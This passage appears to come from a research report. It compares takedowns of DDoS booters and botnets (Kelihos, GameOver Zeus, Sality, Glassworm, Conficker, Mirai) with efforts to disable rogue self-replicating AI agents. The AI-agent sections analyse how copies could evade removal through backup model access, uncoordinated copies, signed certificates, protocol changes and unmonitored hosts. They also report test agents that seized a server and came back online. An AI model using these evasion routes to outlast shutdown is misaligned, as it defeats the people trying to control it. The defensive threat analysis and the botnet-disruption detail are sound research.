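The best measurements of how long the effects of police action last come from University of Cambridge research on DDoS-for-hire websites, or booters, where customers pay a few dollars to have a target flooded with traffic. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used five years of attack records and a statistical model of what would have happened without police action. Closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. An FBI operation in December 2018 that combined many website seizures with arrests cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

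*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) examines an international campaign against booters that began in December 2022. About half of the sites seized that month came back, typically within a day, and all of those seized in May 2023 came back, typically within two days. The returning sites had 80–90% fewer visitors, because customers did not find the new addresses or did not trust them. Global attacks fell by 20–40% after the December action and hardly at all after the May one. Any reduction in the total lasted no longer than about six weeks.

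The newest campaign seems to fit this pattern. In April 2026 police in 21 countries contacted or otherwise targeted more than 75,000 users of booters, took down 53 domains and made four arrests. Cloudflare reports that attack traffic then fell from its April peak and suggests that the campaign may be a cause. But Cloudflare blocked 4.8 trillion web requests a month in the third quarter, almost the same as the average for the first half of the year, so the fall may be just a return to normal after an unusual month. The number of attacks on networks rose by about half.

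Booters recover quickly from seizures because a website is easy to copy, but lost customers are harder to replace. The December 2022 seizures hurt the booters' business more than their infrastructure. A rogue AI agent that supports itself by selling something would also lose buyers each time its website or account was seized, but an agent that steals what it needs would not have this weakness.

### What brings a botnet back

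Many leading operators remain free because they live in countries that don't extradite them, often Russia. US prosecutors allege that the head of the Qakbot group switched to other ways of getting into company networks after the seizure. Operation Endgame links SocGholish, which it hit in 2026, to Evil Corp, the group behind the older Zeus and Dridex malware. When operators remain free, they may continue their business even after a takedown ends a malware program.

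Botnets can return after police seize their command servers because the operators keep the source code and often much of their equipment. Cisco's security researchers concluded that the Qakbot seizure had hit the command servers but not the systems that sent infected emails, and they found the same people spreading ransomware soon afterwards. Emotet returned through machines infected with TrickBot, a different botnet, so it did not need any of its old bots. Kimwolf's current program no longer looks for victims, and separate programs infect new machines. Seizing Kimwolf's command servers would leave those programs running unless police found those programs' servers too.

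Operators who rent out their malware have a reason to return as long as customers will pay. After taking down Smokeloader, police tried to reduce this demand by using a seized database that listed its customers. They arrested some, searched homes and visited others to warn them. Customers can also switch to a rival, which keeps criminals supplied even if one brand never recovers.

**Vulnerable devices.** A takedown without a clean-up leaves the same vulnerable devices online for anyone to infect. Krebs on Security reports that on 2 January 2026 the security company Synthient published the flaw that Kimwolf used to spread. This slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but several other botnets then copied the method and competed for the same devices. Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (2013) reports that after companies took over Kelihos.B, a successor to the original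 Kelihos, in 2012, a very similar network replaced it in less than a day. Security firms disagreed over whether it was the same botnet, but the effect on people receiving its spam would have been much the same.

### How far this applies to AI agents

Of the measures used against botnets, arrests have the best record of preventing a return. Rogue AI agents have no operator to arrest, and arresting whoever released them would not stop the copies, so defenders would lose one of their strongest tools.

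Each copy might also be able to do the work that a botnet's operators do after a seizure, such as renting servers, changing the code and finding new victims. Bots that a takedown misses can do nothing until a person reaches them, but a takedown that misses 5% of AI agents might leave hundreds that could try to rebuild. Many of them might be unable to, since few of the later generations in Palisade's tests managed to copy themselves.

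A bot can wait for years until its operator returns, but an API-dependent agent can't plan a recovery without its model. If every copy of an agent lost its model at once and none had a backup ready, the population would not recover unless a person revived it. A complete cut-off could therefore be more permanent than almost any botnet takedown.

This makes the backup channels even more important than they are for botnets. Defenders could borrow the method in *Beheading Hydras* by running a captured agent on an isolated network, blocking its calls to the model provider, and recording what it tries next. They would learn which spare keys, providers or open models it had prepared. The results would be less reliable than for a bot, which follows fixed rules. An agent that still had a small local model might try something different in every run, so defenders would need many runs to see most of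 its options.

Copies of an agent that appear independent might depend on the same services. StealC and Amadey came from separate criminal groups, but Microsoft's investigators found that both relied on the same infrastructure, which let them attack both at once. Agents running the same model might likewise choose the same hosting companies or unofficial sellers of model access without coordinating.

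At least once, AI agents have resumed their activity after losing a shared server. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet about two days after the company replaced the package server they had taken over, whereas Emotet took ten months to return and Kimwolf's operators took six weeks to build new servers. The comparison overstates the agents' ability to recover, because OpenAI had restarted the tests itself and supplied both the computing power and a replacement server with exploitable flaws, although no person was directing the agents.

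## Disabling botnets that have no central server

Seizing servers does little against a peer-to-peer botnet, because the bots pass orders to one another. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* quotes Europol, the European Union's police agency, as saying that removing some parts of such a network does not necessarily bring down the rest. Defenders have still been able to disable several of these botnets from the inside, because each bot has to accept contact from unknown machines.

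### How the bots find one another

Each bot stores a peer list, which holds the internet addresses of some other bots. It contacts them at regular intervals to check that they still answer and to exchange new addresses and orders. A new bot starts with a list that comes with the malicious program.

Most bots are behind a home router or company firewall, which lets them contact other bots but stops other bots from contacting them first. The network therefore depends on a minority of bots with publicly reachable addresses, which Sality researchers call super peers. Fewer than 1% of Sality's bots were reachable in 2012.

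Defenders who join a modern peer-to-peer botnet can't give its bots orders, because the operator signs each order with a secret key. The bots carry a matching public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to produce them. Older botnets such as Storm lacked this protection, and researchers showed in 2008 that anyone could make Storm's bots run a program of their choice. Some later designs had a smaller weakness. GameOver Zeus, which stole banking logins, signed its orders but did not number them, so an outsider could have sent an old order again.

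Defenders exploit the fact that signatures protect the orders but not the peer lists. To check that a new peer was genuine, a bot would need some central authority to vouch for it, and peer-to-peer designs exist to avoid having one.

### Listing the bots

Defenders first need to find the bots. They can crawl the network with a program that asks a known bot for its peer list, then asks those peers for theirs, and so on, but only publicly reachable bots can answer. Defenders can also plant a false peer, known as a sensor, and wait for bots to contact it. A sensor also finds bots behind routers, because those bots start the contact themselves.

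Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues compared the two methods in *SoK: P2PWNED* (2013), using botnets active in November 2012. They planted their sensors three weeks in advance and counted addresses over 24 hours.

| Botnet | Addresses found by crawling | Of these, answered the crawler | Addresses that contacted the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sality, version 3 | 22,351 | 8,244 | 912,090 |
| Sality, version 4 | 2,113 | 846 | 95,809 |
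| GameOver Zeus | 63,976 | 8,306 | 193,495 |
| ZeroAccess, version 2 (largest of four networks) | 350,436 | 88,804 | 443,039 |

Crawling alone would have missed about 98% of Sality's addresses. Crawling worked better on ZeroAccess because its bots also listed peers that nobody could reach from outside.

The sensor counts somewhat overstate the number of machines, since many home connections change address during the day. GameOver Zeus gave each bot a permanent identifier, and the sensor recorded only about 140,000 identifiers across its 193,000 addresses. Any list of bots also goes out of date quickly, as up to 25,000 new machines joined GameOver Zeus on some days.

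### Replacing the peers

Once defenders can reach the bots, they try to replace the entries in the bots' peer lists with sinkholes. Rossow and colleagues divide the attack into three steps. Defenders first announce their sinkholes to as many bots as possible. They then delete or overwrite every other entry, so that the bots lose contact with one another. Finally, they block any backup channel the bots would use when the network seems to have failed. If all three steps work, the bots communicate only with the defenders' sinkholes. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* describes the result as a peer-to-peer network turned into a centralised one.

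Defenders could also separate the bots without a sinkhole, but they would lose their record of infected machines and any chance to correct a mistake. In tests on single bots, Rossow and colleagues found that publicly reachable bots recovered quickly because other bots still knew their addresses and contacted them. Bots behind routers could stay isolated forever unless they had a backup way to reconnect. So an attack on part of a network may fail even if the same attack on the whole network would succeed.

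The four botnet families that were active at the time differed widely in how well they resisted prototypes of the attack.

| Botnet | How a false entry gets into the list | What gets in the defenders' way | Backup channel | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos | One message can replace the whole list | Frequent changes to encryption and protocol | Domain name leading to other infected machines | Fairly easy |
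| ZeroAccess | Fake entries with recent timestamps push out real ones | Real peers keep announcing themselves, so defenders have to keep sending | None, but its add-on programs might restore contact | Feasible |
| GameOver Zeus | Up to ten entries per message | Bots block addresses that send too many requests | After seven days without updates, fixed addresses and then 1,000 generated domain names a week | Hard |
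| Sality | Only entries with a poor reputation can be replaced | Bots rate each peer on how reliably it answers | None, but other malware it installed might restore contact | Very hard |

The age of these botnets was a poor guide to how hard they were to disable. ZeroAccess, one of the longest-lived, had survived since 2009 but was among the easier ones to sinkhole. Botnets that nobody has seriously attacked make peer-to-peer designs look stronger than they are, and a population of AI agents that had been left alone would also look stronger than it was.

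### Kelihos and ZeroAccess

Defenders repeatedly took over the Kelihos spam botnet. Researchers disabled its predecessor, Waledac, in September 2010. The first version of Kelihos appeared three months later, according to CrowdStrike's *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER*, and its operator rebuilt it after each takeover. In the March 2012 takeover, according to Sophos, defenders introduced fake peer entries that spread through the network until they had replaced the bots' entire peer lists.

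CrowdStrike says each rebuilt version of Kelihos was more robust, but Rossow and colleagues thought the third would fall to the same attack because its protocol was effectively unchanged. The fifth version lasted from summer 2013 until April 2017, when the US Justice Department and CrowdStrike took it over. The technique had worked repeatedly by then, but the botnet kept coming back while its operator, Pyotr Levashov, was free. Spanish police arrested him at about the time of the takeover, and Kelihos has not returned.

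ZeroAccess made money mainly by having infected computers click on online advertisements. The security company Symantec estimated that the botnet had about 1.9 million bots on a given day in August 2013. Symantec had found a way to sinkhole them, but in late June it noticed that the operators were using the peer-to-peer network to distribute a new version that fixed the weakness. Symantec started its attack in mid-July, before the update had reached every bot, and detached more than 500,000 of them, leaving the rest under the operators' control.

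In December 2013, Microsoft and European police used a court order and seizures in several countries to go after the servers that controlled which advertisements the bots clicked, rather than the peer-to-peer network itself. The operators sent the bots new instructions within a day. They then sent an update containing the words "WHITE FLAG", which Microsoft took to mean that they had given up.

Researchers at Dell SecureWorks, another security company, saw the same network distributing click-fraud instructions again from March to July 2014 and once more in January 2015. Over nine days in January they counted about 55,000 addresses, roughly 3% of Symantec's daily figure from 2013, though the two counts used different methods. They found no sign of new infections. The December action had cut off the operators' income, but the surviving bots could still receive orders.

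### GameOver Zeus

Rossow and colleagues had warned that, as long as GameOver Zeus's generated domain names still worked, a sinkhole would hold the botnet only temporarily, and that defenders would have to both attack the peer lists and get several domain registries to cooperate. Operation Tovar did both in June 2014.

The US government estimated that the botnet had between 500,000 and a million infected computers, and criminals also used it to spread the CryptoLocker ransomware. Police from more than ten countries worked with several security companies on the takedown. The defenders overwrote the bots' peer lists and redirected the bots to substitute servers under a US court order. They also worked out in advance which domain names the bots would generate and blocked or redirected them. In July the Justice Department told the court that all or nearly all the active infected computers were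 communicating only with the substitute servers.

The old network did not come back, but about five weeks after the takedown the security company Malcovery found spam that installed a new version built largely from the same code. The new version had no peer-to-peer network and found its servers through generated domain names. Arbor Networks, which registered some of those names to count the bots, saw about 12,000 IP addresses in three weeks. The new version stayed far smaller than the original. US prosecutors had charged the alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, but nobody arrested him, so the people who made the original could probably still build another.

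Operation Tovar probably worked better than the ZeroAccess actions because it closed the backup channel at the same time as the main one and reached almost every bot. It also needed more partners, because a security company can send false peer lists on its own if the law allows it, but only registries and courts can stop a thousand new domain names a week.

### Sality

Sality was the hardest of the four to sinkhole in 2012, and it lasted until 31 August 2026. It began in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files and spread when people copied them, and it gained its peer-to-peer network in 2008. The operator used it to install other malware that stole logins, sent spam and flooded websites with traffic.

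The Sality botnet had more than a million infected machines at its peak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet*. By the time of the takedown, it had shrunk to a small fraction of that, even though no one had disabled it. Some reports, such as Kapko's (2026) *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, give a figure of 11 million infected devices. That figure seems to come from Europol's count of 11 million internet addresses over two decades, and one machine can use many addresses in that time.

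Sality's bots were hard to sinkhole because they rated one another, according to CrowdStrike's *Inside the Sality Botnet Disruption Operation* (2026), as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. Every 40 minutes, a bot checked whether the super peers on its list were online. A peer gained reputation if it answered and lost reputation if it didn't, and the bot eventually deleted peers that failed to answer. Bots shared only the addresses of peers with a good reputation.

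In 2012, Rossow and colleagues had their sinkholes follow the protocol exactly and earn a good reputation, so that bots spread the sinkholes' addresses. But the bots also kept their real peers. The researchers found that they could remove a highly rated peer only by forging an announcement that appeared to come from the peer's address but gave a different port (the number that directs traffic to a particular program on a machine). The bot would update its entry and then look for the peer at the wrong port. This worked only on publicly reachable bots, because the others couldn't receive unrequested messages.

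The 2026 operation reached machines that the 2012 method could not. According to Infosecurity Magazine, CrowdStrike manipulated the protocol during the checks that bots make every 40 minutes, which caused bots to remove their real peers. CrowdStrike then put sinkholes into the emptied peer lists. This may have worked on bots behind routers because those bots start the checks themselves. The checks were also 40 minutes apart in 2012, so at least this part of the protocol had not changed in 14 years. According to The Next Web (2026), Tillmann Werner, who worked on both the 2012 research and the 2026 operation, called the operation the most complex botnet takeover CrowdStrike had done.

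Sality had no backup channel of its own, but its bots could fetch new malware from ordinary websites, which might have restored the operator's control. Other partners blocked this route. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that American agencies seized Sality-linked domains in the United States while authorities in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others in Europe. Europol had supported efforts to find the botnet's infrastructure since 2017, and the partners held weekly calls in the final weeks. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks infected machines, began working with internet providers to warn their owners.

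The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* reported that more than 15,000 machines were still connected. By 4 September, CrowdStrike's count was more than 33,000, according to Smith's *Sality Botnet Disrupted, but Infected PCs Still Need Cleanup*. The higher number doesn't necessarily mean that Sality was still spreading, because a sinkhole can count a computer only after someone switches it on.

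CrowdStrike says the botnet is irrecoverable, according to Kapko. This is plausible for the isolated machines, because they have no working peers and no backup, and most are probably behind routers, so the botnet's operator can't contact them first. But the takedown may have missed some super peers, and each of those could pass genuine addresses to any bot that still listed it as a peer.

The claim does not extend to the operator, whom the police have neither named nor arrested. CrowdStrike places the group in the Russian region of Bashkortostan. The operator presumably still has the program and the signing key, and The Record reports that it is unclear whether the takedown will prevent a new botnet. There seem to have been no public reports of one since, but this is weak evidence so far that none will appear, because Kelihos took three months to follow Waledac.

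The operator may also still be earning some money from the old machines. For about eight years Sality mainly installed EggJagger, a program that replaces cryptocurrency addresses copied to the clipboard with the operator's own. CrowdStrike estimated that EggJagger had stolen at least $150,000. As Smith points out, the takedown did not remove malware that was already running. EggJagger doesn't need a new command each time it replaces an address.

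### Glassworm

Glassworm used several independent channels instead of a peer network of its own. It infected software developers through doctored code-editor extensions and software packages, and its operators used stolen logins to put malicious code into more than 300 projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site. According to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026), infected machines could find the operators in four ways:

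- In the Solana blockchain, where the operators put server addresses in the notes attached to transactions.
- Through the file-sharing network BitTorrent, whose users' computers jointly store small pieces of data. The bots looked for data published under keys built into their program.
- In the titles of events on Google Calendar, which held encoded pointers to the servers.
- By connecting directly to rented servers, which delivered the malware itself.

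GlassWorm's main channel was the blockchain and the other three were backups, according to SecurityWeek's *GlassWorm Botnet Disrupted*. On 26 May 2026 at 14:00 UTC, CrowdStrike, Google and Shadowserver disrupted all four channels at once. CrowdStrike says all infected machines now contact a harmless address it controls.

iTnews' *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs* suggests that CrowdStrike used an Eclipse attack on the BitTorrent channel, which surrounds the place where the bots look for data with the defenders' machines, so that the bots get answers only from those machines. CrowdStrike declined to give details. Google could presumably remove the calendar events, and hosting companies could close the rented servers.

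How the takedown dealt with the blockchain is harder to explain, because nobody can delete the notes and the operators could in principle publish a new address at any time. Defenders would have to stop the bots from reading the new note or make them ignore it. The operation's success therefore depends on a step that outsiders can't check, and the main evidence that it worked is CrowdStrike's account, written just after the takedown. Kimwolf's directory on the Ethereum blockchain poses the same problem.

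CrowdStrike thinks the operators are probably based in Russia, and it reported no arrests. They may still have developers' logins that they copied before the takedown, which would help them infect new machines unless the developers have changed them.

### Infiltrating a population of AI agents

These cases show that defenders can take over a network from the inside if its members follow the same fixed rules and accept strangers as peers, even if the operator signs the orders. Nobody has tried this on rogue AI agents, so any claim about how it would work on them is an inference.

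The simplest way for agents to resist a takedown would be to have no common channel. An agent that can plan for itself could copy itself and raise money without hearing from any other copy. Defenders would have no peer lists to overwrite, and a captured copy might reveal nothing about where the others were, so defenders would have to find each one separately.

Copies of an agent that never communicate may waste time attacking the same machines, and they can't tell each other about a new way of breaking in or warn each other about a new removal method. If Crawley and Tanaka are right that agents may need to pool their work to grow, a population of these copies might shrink no matter how large it became. But if each copy could produce more than one successor on its own, the population could still grow.

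Some agents would have to depend on others. Copies on cameras and routers, for example, would need to call a model on a GPU machine. Defenders who found that machine could see which addresses were calling it, much as they can with a sensor in a botnet, and could then replace it with a machine of their own. Unlike a sinkhole, a replacement that ran a model could also send the copies false plans.

Agents that chose to coordinate could probably verify one another's identity better than Sality's bots did. An agent could give each of its copies a signed certificate so that they could recognise one another without a central authority. Academic researchers had already published designs for tougher peer-to-peer botnets by 2013, but Rossow and colleagues knew of no real botnet that used them. A capable agent might put in the effort to build one.

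An agent has to keep its certificate on a machine that usually belongs to somebody else, so defenders who took over the machine could copy the certificate and pose as that agent. The other agents could reject the certificate only after learning of the capture, and the warning would have to travel through the same network.

Agents could limit the damage by giving each copy few contacts, but then copies would lose touch more easily. Suppose that defenders have secretly captured 5% of the copies, that copies last 14 days on average (as in the earlier example), and that nobody adds new contacts.

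| Contacts per copy | Chance that at least one contact is a captured copy | Chance that every contact is gone after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 25% |
| 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.01% |

If each copy had three contacts, a quarter of the surviving copies would lose all of theirs within two weeks. With 20, most copies would be giving information to the defenders. Agents could replace lost contacts, but each new contact could also be a captured copy. The calculation assumes that copies disappear independently. Faster removal would make the problem worse for the agents.

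Copies that lost contact might still find one another if they run the same model, because they may independently choose the same public website to leave a message on. OpenAI's agents set up a new message board on the day they got back onto the internet. Defenders could try to predict such choices by asking the same model many times where it would look, then watch those places. This would be easy with a published model. It would work less well if the agents' notes had made their behaviour diverge, and it would be hard if the model were secret and its developer could not help.

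Defenders could also mislead agents through the messages the agents send one another, which they can't do to bots that accept only signed orders. A bot acts only on short orders in a fixed format, but agents that learn from one another have to read ordinary text and judge whether to act on it. For example, a captured copy, whose certificate would be genuine, could recommend a hosting company that cooperates with the police. A careful agent could test the advice on an expendable machine, though this would take some time.

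Agents may also notice an attack that bots can't. When a Sality bot's peers vanished, it followed its usual routine and accepted the sinkholes as replacements. An agent that lost all its contacts within an hour could suspect an attack and look for others through a different route. Defenders might therefore have one good chance to surprise a population of agents.

Agents could also change their protocol before defenders were ready. Sality kept its 40-minute checks for at least 14 years, which gave researchers plenty of time to study them, whereas ZeroAccess's operators were already fixing a weakness when Symantec attacked. Agents able to write their own code could in principle make such changes every week. But copies that were offline during a change would still be using the old rules, so each update would cut off some of the population unless the other copies kept listening for messages that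 followed those rules.

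## How fast infected machines are cleaned up

CrowdStrike took over the Sality botnet but did not clean the infected computers. Cleaning may matter more than a takedown against rogue AI agents, because they have no operator to be cut off from and defenders might have to remove copies machine by machine.

### Counting infected machines

A sinkhole logs the internet address of every bot that contacts it. Defenders can also record traffic to a network telescope, a large block of addresses that no device uses, to count bots that scan for new victims.

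Both methods count addresses, which are a poor guide to the number of machines. One computer can appear under many addresses, as computers infected with Sality did, and several infected computers in the same home or office can look like one because they usually share an address.

Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2009), in *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, measured both errors on Torpig, a botnet that stole bank logins. Torpig's bots generated a new domain name each week, and the operators had not registered the names for the coming weeks. The researchers bought those names in January 2009 and controlled the botnet for ten days, until the operators sent out a new version of the program. Each bot reported an identifier based mainly on its hard disk's serial number, so the researchers could count machines. They counted 182,800 machines and 1,247,642 IP addresses, almost seven per machine. One machine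 used 694 addresses in the ten days.

| Country | Addresses | Machines | Addresses per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 383,077 | 46,508 | 8.2 |
| Germany | 325,816 | 24,413 | 13.3 |
| United States | 158,209 | 54,627 | 2.9 |
| Netherlands | 4,073 | 2,331 | 1.7 |

Germany had fewer than half as many infected machines as the United States, but counting IP addresses made it appear to have twice as many. In some networks, counting addresses instead understated infections, because 9,336 machines shared only 2,753 addresses.

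Counting addresses over a short period removes most of the error caused by machines changing address. Torpig's bots contacted the server every 20 minutes, and few changed address within an hour, so the hourly counts of addresses and machines differed by only 1.3%. The daily counts differed by 36.5%. But an hourly count misses machines that are switched off. About 49,000 Torpig bots were online at a typical moment, roughly a quarter of the 183,000 machines that Stone-Gross and colleagues saw over ten days. They saw 1.2 million addresses in the same period, so any of these three figures could have been reported as the botnet's size.

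### Conficker's half-life

If the same share of infections disappears every week, the number of infected machines decays exponentially. After *t* weeks it is *N*(*t*) = *H*e^(−γ*t*), where *H* is the starting number and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The half-life, the time it takes the number to halve, is 0.69/γ weeks.

The best long-term data come from Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008 and spread between Windows computers through a flaw Microsoft had just patched. In early 2009 a coalition of companies and researchers blocked or took over most of the domain names through which the worm could receive commands, and its operators later abandoned it. After that, the number of infected machines depended mainly on how fast the worm spread and how fast people cleaned or replaced their computers.

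In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) used the sinkhole's logs for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. They counted addresses per hour, divided by each country's number of broadband subscribers, and discarded the 10% of weekly values that looked most like sinkhole failures. They excluded India because its providers put many customers behind shared addresses. For each country, they fitted a growth curve that levels off, followed by exponential decay. This model explained at least 95% of the variation in every country.

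The Conficker worm could copy itself without orders, so infections kept rising long after its operators had lost most of their control. Infections in most countries peaked around the end of 2010, when the worm had apparently run out of unprotected computers.

The decline was slow. The table converts the decay rates that Asghari and colleagues found into half-lives.

| Countries | Decline per year | Half-life | Share left after five years |
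|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest | About 23% | 2.7 years | 27% |
| Median | 37% | 1.5 years | 10% |
| Fastest | Over 50% | Under 1 year | Under 3% |

At the median rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one. Belarus had the fastest decline even though its peak was well above the median, so a country with many infected machines was not necessarily slow to clean them up.

Conficker was still spreading during the decline, so these half-lives probably understate the removal rate. A net fall of 0.9% a week could mean that owners cleaned 0.9% of the machines and the worm infected no new ones, or that owners cleaned 2% and the worm added 1.1%. The sinkhole data can't separate the two, although Asghari and colleagues note that reinfection was a major problem for some companies.

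Close to a million machines were still infected when the study was written. DomainTools reported more than 700,000 infected addresses contacting the command domains nearly seven years after the worm appeared.

### National clean-up campaigns

Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, set up national centres to help clean infected computers. The centres typically collected data on infections, passed it to internet providers, and offered owners advice and free removal tools. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster in these countries. The difference had a p-value of 0.54, so chance alone would often produce a gap that large.

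The test is weak evidence that the campaigns were useless. Only about seven countries had a campaign, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. The German centre opened in 2010, and its staff said much of the country's response to Conficker had come earlier. Providers may also have ignored the reports because the botnet no longer had an operator. But as Asghari and colleagues point out, that would still mean the campaigns had failed to get machines cleaned.

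The Netherlands is a possible exception. Its two largest internet providers ran their own programmes, and the share of Dutch infections on home internet providers' networks fell from 72% in 2010 to 37% in 2013, compared with a fall from 81% to 75% in countries without campaigns. Data from one country can't establish that the programmes caused the drop, but they suggest that individual providers' efforts may matter more than whether a national centre exists.

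Ignoring a botnet without an operator also carries a risk, because many of the neglected machines were probably open to newer malware. About 15% of the addresses that contacted the GameOver Zeus sinkhole in late 2014 also appeared in Conficker's logs. That figure may be too high because addresses change and are shared, and a day-by-day comparison gave 6%.

### Mirai's rise and fall

Mirai infected cameras, video recorders and home routers by guessing factory passwords. Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* reports that the number of infected devices doubled every 76 minutes at first.

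In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked the botnet with a network telescope of 4.7 million addresses. They could recognise Mirai's probes because each one carried the target's own address in a field that normally holds a random number. Over seven months they recorded these probes from 55.4 million addresses, about 90 times their estimate of the most devices infected at once. To estimate the number of devices, they counted only the addresses that were scanning at the start of each hour.

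Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000. It later peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November 2016 and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. That decline implies a half-life of roughly 35 days, about a fifteenth of Conficker's median half-life.

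Restarting a device clears Mirai from its memory, which helps explain the short half-life. But some of the devices that dropped out of the telescope's count may still have been infected. Mirai's author had published the source code, and rival operators built new versions that removed competitors' malware from the devices they infected. If malware with a different scanning method took over a camera, the telescope would no longer count that camera. The wider Mirai family survived. *Can ISPs help mitigate IoT malware?*, which uses more than four years of earlier and later data on Mirai-like infections, still ranks it among the dominant families.

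### A trial of warning the owners

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) tested whether internet providers could speed up the cleaning of Mirai. A European provider with several million customers randomly assigned 123 customers with infected devices to one of three groups. It emailed one group, sent nothing to another, and quarantined the third. The quarantine blocked nearly all internet use except 41 approved sites and showed customers a warning with instructions. Customers could usually end the quarantine themselves by filling in a form saying what they had done.

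The researchers also followed three groups outside the randomised trial. They counted a customer as clean only if the infection was gone within 14 days and did not reappear in the next 21.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Randomised** | | | |
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
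| **Not randomised** | | | |
| Quarantine, older wording | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Cheaper brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Email made no measurable difference to cleanup. Quarantine did, but each group had only about 40 customers, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A rough calculation puts it between 3 and 34 percentage points.

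Phone interviews suggest that email failed because many customers missed or forgot the message. Only 8 of the 16 emailed customers interviewed remembered it, whereas all 18 who had received the newer quarantine notice remembered theirs. About 40% of quarantined customers told the provider that they had disconnected a device, against 7.5% of emailed customers. Many did not understand the problem. About a third of quarantined customers ran antivirus software on their computer, which does not clean an infected camera, but 90% of those customers were free of the infection within two weeks anyway.

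A single half-life describes the no-notice group poorly. With a constant half-life of 66 hours, only about 3% of infections would have been left after 14 days, but 26% were. About 37% of infections disappeared within an hour, while those that survived the first five days then declined with a half-life of about two weeks. Some of the 26% may have been devices that had been clean for a while and were then reinfected, which the researchers could not distinguish from continuous infections. Either way, the average infection lasted much longer than the median.

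Çetin and colleagues also tested how quickly a cleaned device would catch Mirai again. They infected seven vulnerable devices in a laboratory, stopped the malware by restarting them, and put them back online. Six caught it again, after average times ranging from under 2 minutes to 47 minutes. The seventh, a camera, blocked all logins for 30 minutes after each failed attempt and was still clean after 48 hours. Yet only 5 of the 97 customers in the earlier quarantine group showed signs of infection again in the following five months.

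The researchers could not explain the difference. Customers may have left the device unplugged, or reset their router in a way that hid the device from the internet. But neither explanation easily accounts for why most customers who received no notice also stayed clean for at least three weeks.

Quarantine has two practical limits. The provider learned about infections from Shadowserver's daily reports, which on a typical day listed only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers' telescope detected. The 92% success rate therefore applies only to infections the provider knew about. Quarantine also costs the provider money and upsets some customers. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, some who ran small businesses from home lost income, and six threatened to cancel their contracts. The harm from an infected camera falls mostly on other people, so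 a provider has little financial reason to quarantine the camera's owner.

### Estimating Sality's half-life

The most recent figures are for Sality, which shrank from a peak of about a million machines to a reported 15,000 at its takedown. That is about six halvings, but Europol's announcement, as reported by The Brussels Times (2026), does not date the peak, so we can't calculate the halving time from it.

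Measurements by Rossow and colleagues can stand in for the missing date. In November 2012, their sensors recorded about a million addresses in a day across Sality's two versions. The takedown came 13.8 years later, which gives a half-life of about 2.3 years. The table shows how the half-life changes with CrowdStrike's later count of 33,000, and with an allowance for machines that changed address during the day. The allowance is based on the ratio of about 1.4 addresses per machine that the same researchers found for GameOver Zeus.

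| Machines in 2012 | Machines in 2026 | Halvings | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 6.1 | 2.3 years |
| 1,000,000 | 33,000 | 4.9 | 2.8 years |
| 730,000 | 33,000 | 4.5 | 3.1 years |

All three estimates are slower than Conficker's median of 1.5 years, which is plausible because Sality still had an operator and nobody had cut it off. The estimates are rough because they compare a one-day sensor count with a sinkhole count that may have missed machines the takeover never reached. They also assume a steady decline between the two dates, which nobody has checked, and they don't show any new infections during that time.

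### Why infections end, and why some don't

Some infections end without anyone trying to remove them, such as when the owner restarts a camera or throws out an old computer. Others end because automatic updates or antivirus software remove the malware, or because somebody persuades the owner to act. How often each happens depends on the device. In the quarantine trial, infections lasted longest among business customers, whose devices were more often routers, security cameras and video-conferencing equipment that people rarely switch off.

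Replacement alone should eventually remove any infection that stays on one device, but owners of infected devices seem slower than average to replace or upgrade them. In many countries, Conficker infections fell more slowly than the share of computers running Windows XP or Vista, the main systems it could infect.

Malware can also block its own removal. Conficker turned off Windows updates and several antivirus products, and stopped the computer from reaching popular security websites. People with pirated copies of Windows often turned off updates themselves for fear of losing the software. With other factors held equal, countries with high piracy rates had infection peaks about 5.5 times as high as countries with low rates.

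Reinfection also keeps the number of infected machines up. Two North American providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers repeatedly ignored notices about Conficker, and that others cleaned their computers but were soon reinfected. As with repeated sweeps, hard-to-clean machines make up a growing share of those still infected.

### What carries over to AI agents

A bot uses very little of its host's computing power or electricity, which is one reason it can stay for years. An agent that runs its own model on the infected machine keeps a graphics card busy. A card that draws 350 watts around the clock uses about 250 kilowatt-hours a month, enough to show up on a household's electricity bill, so copies on home computers would probably not last as long as Conficker infections did. An agent could run only when the owner was away, but then it would have less time to work and to copy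 itself.

Hosting companies switch off servers when the payments stop, which would end many infections on rented servers. An abandoned copy of an AI agent would not last there as it could on a forgotten home computer. Long-lived copies would more likely be on powerful machines that somebody pays for but nobody checks, such as a workstation in a university laboratory. No one seems to have counted these machines.

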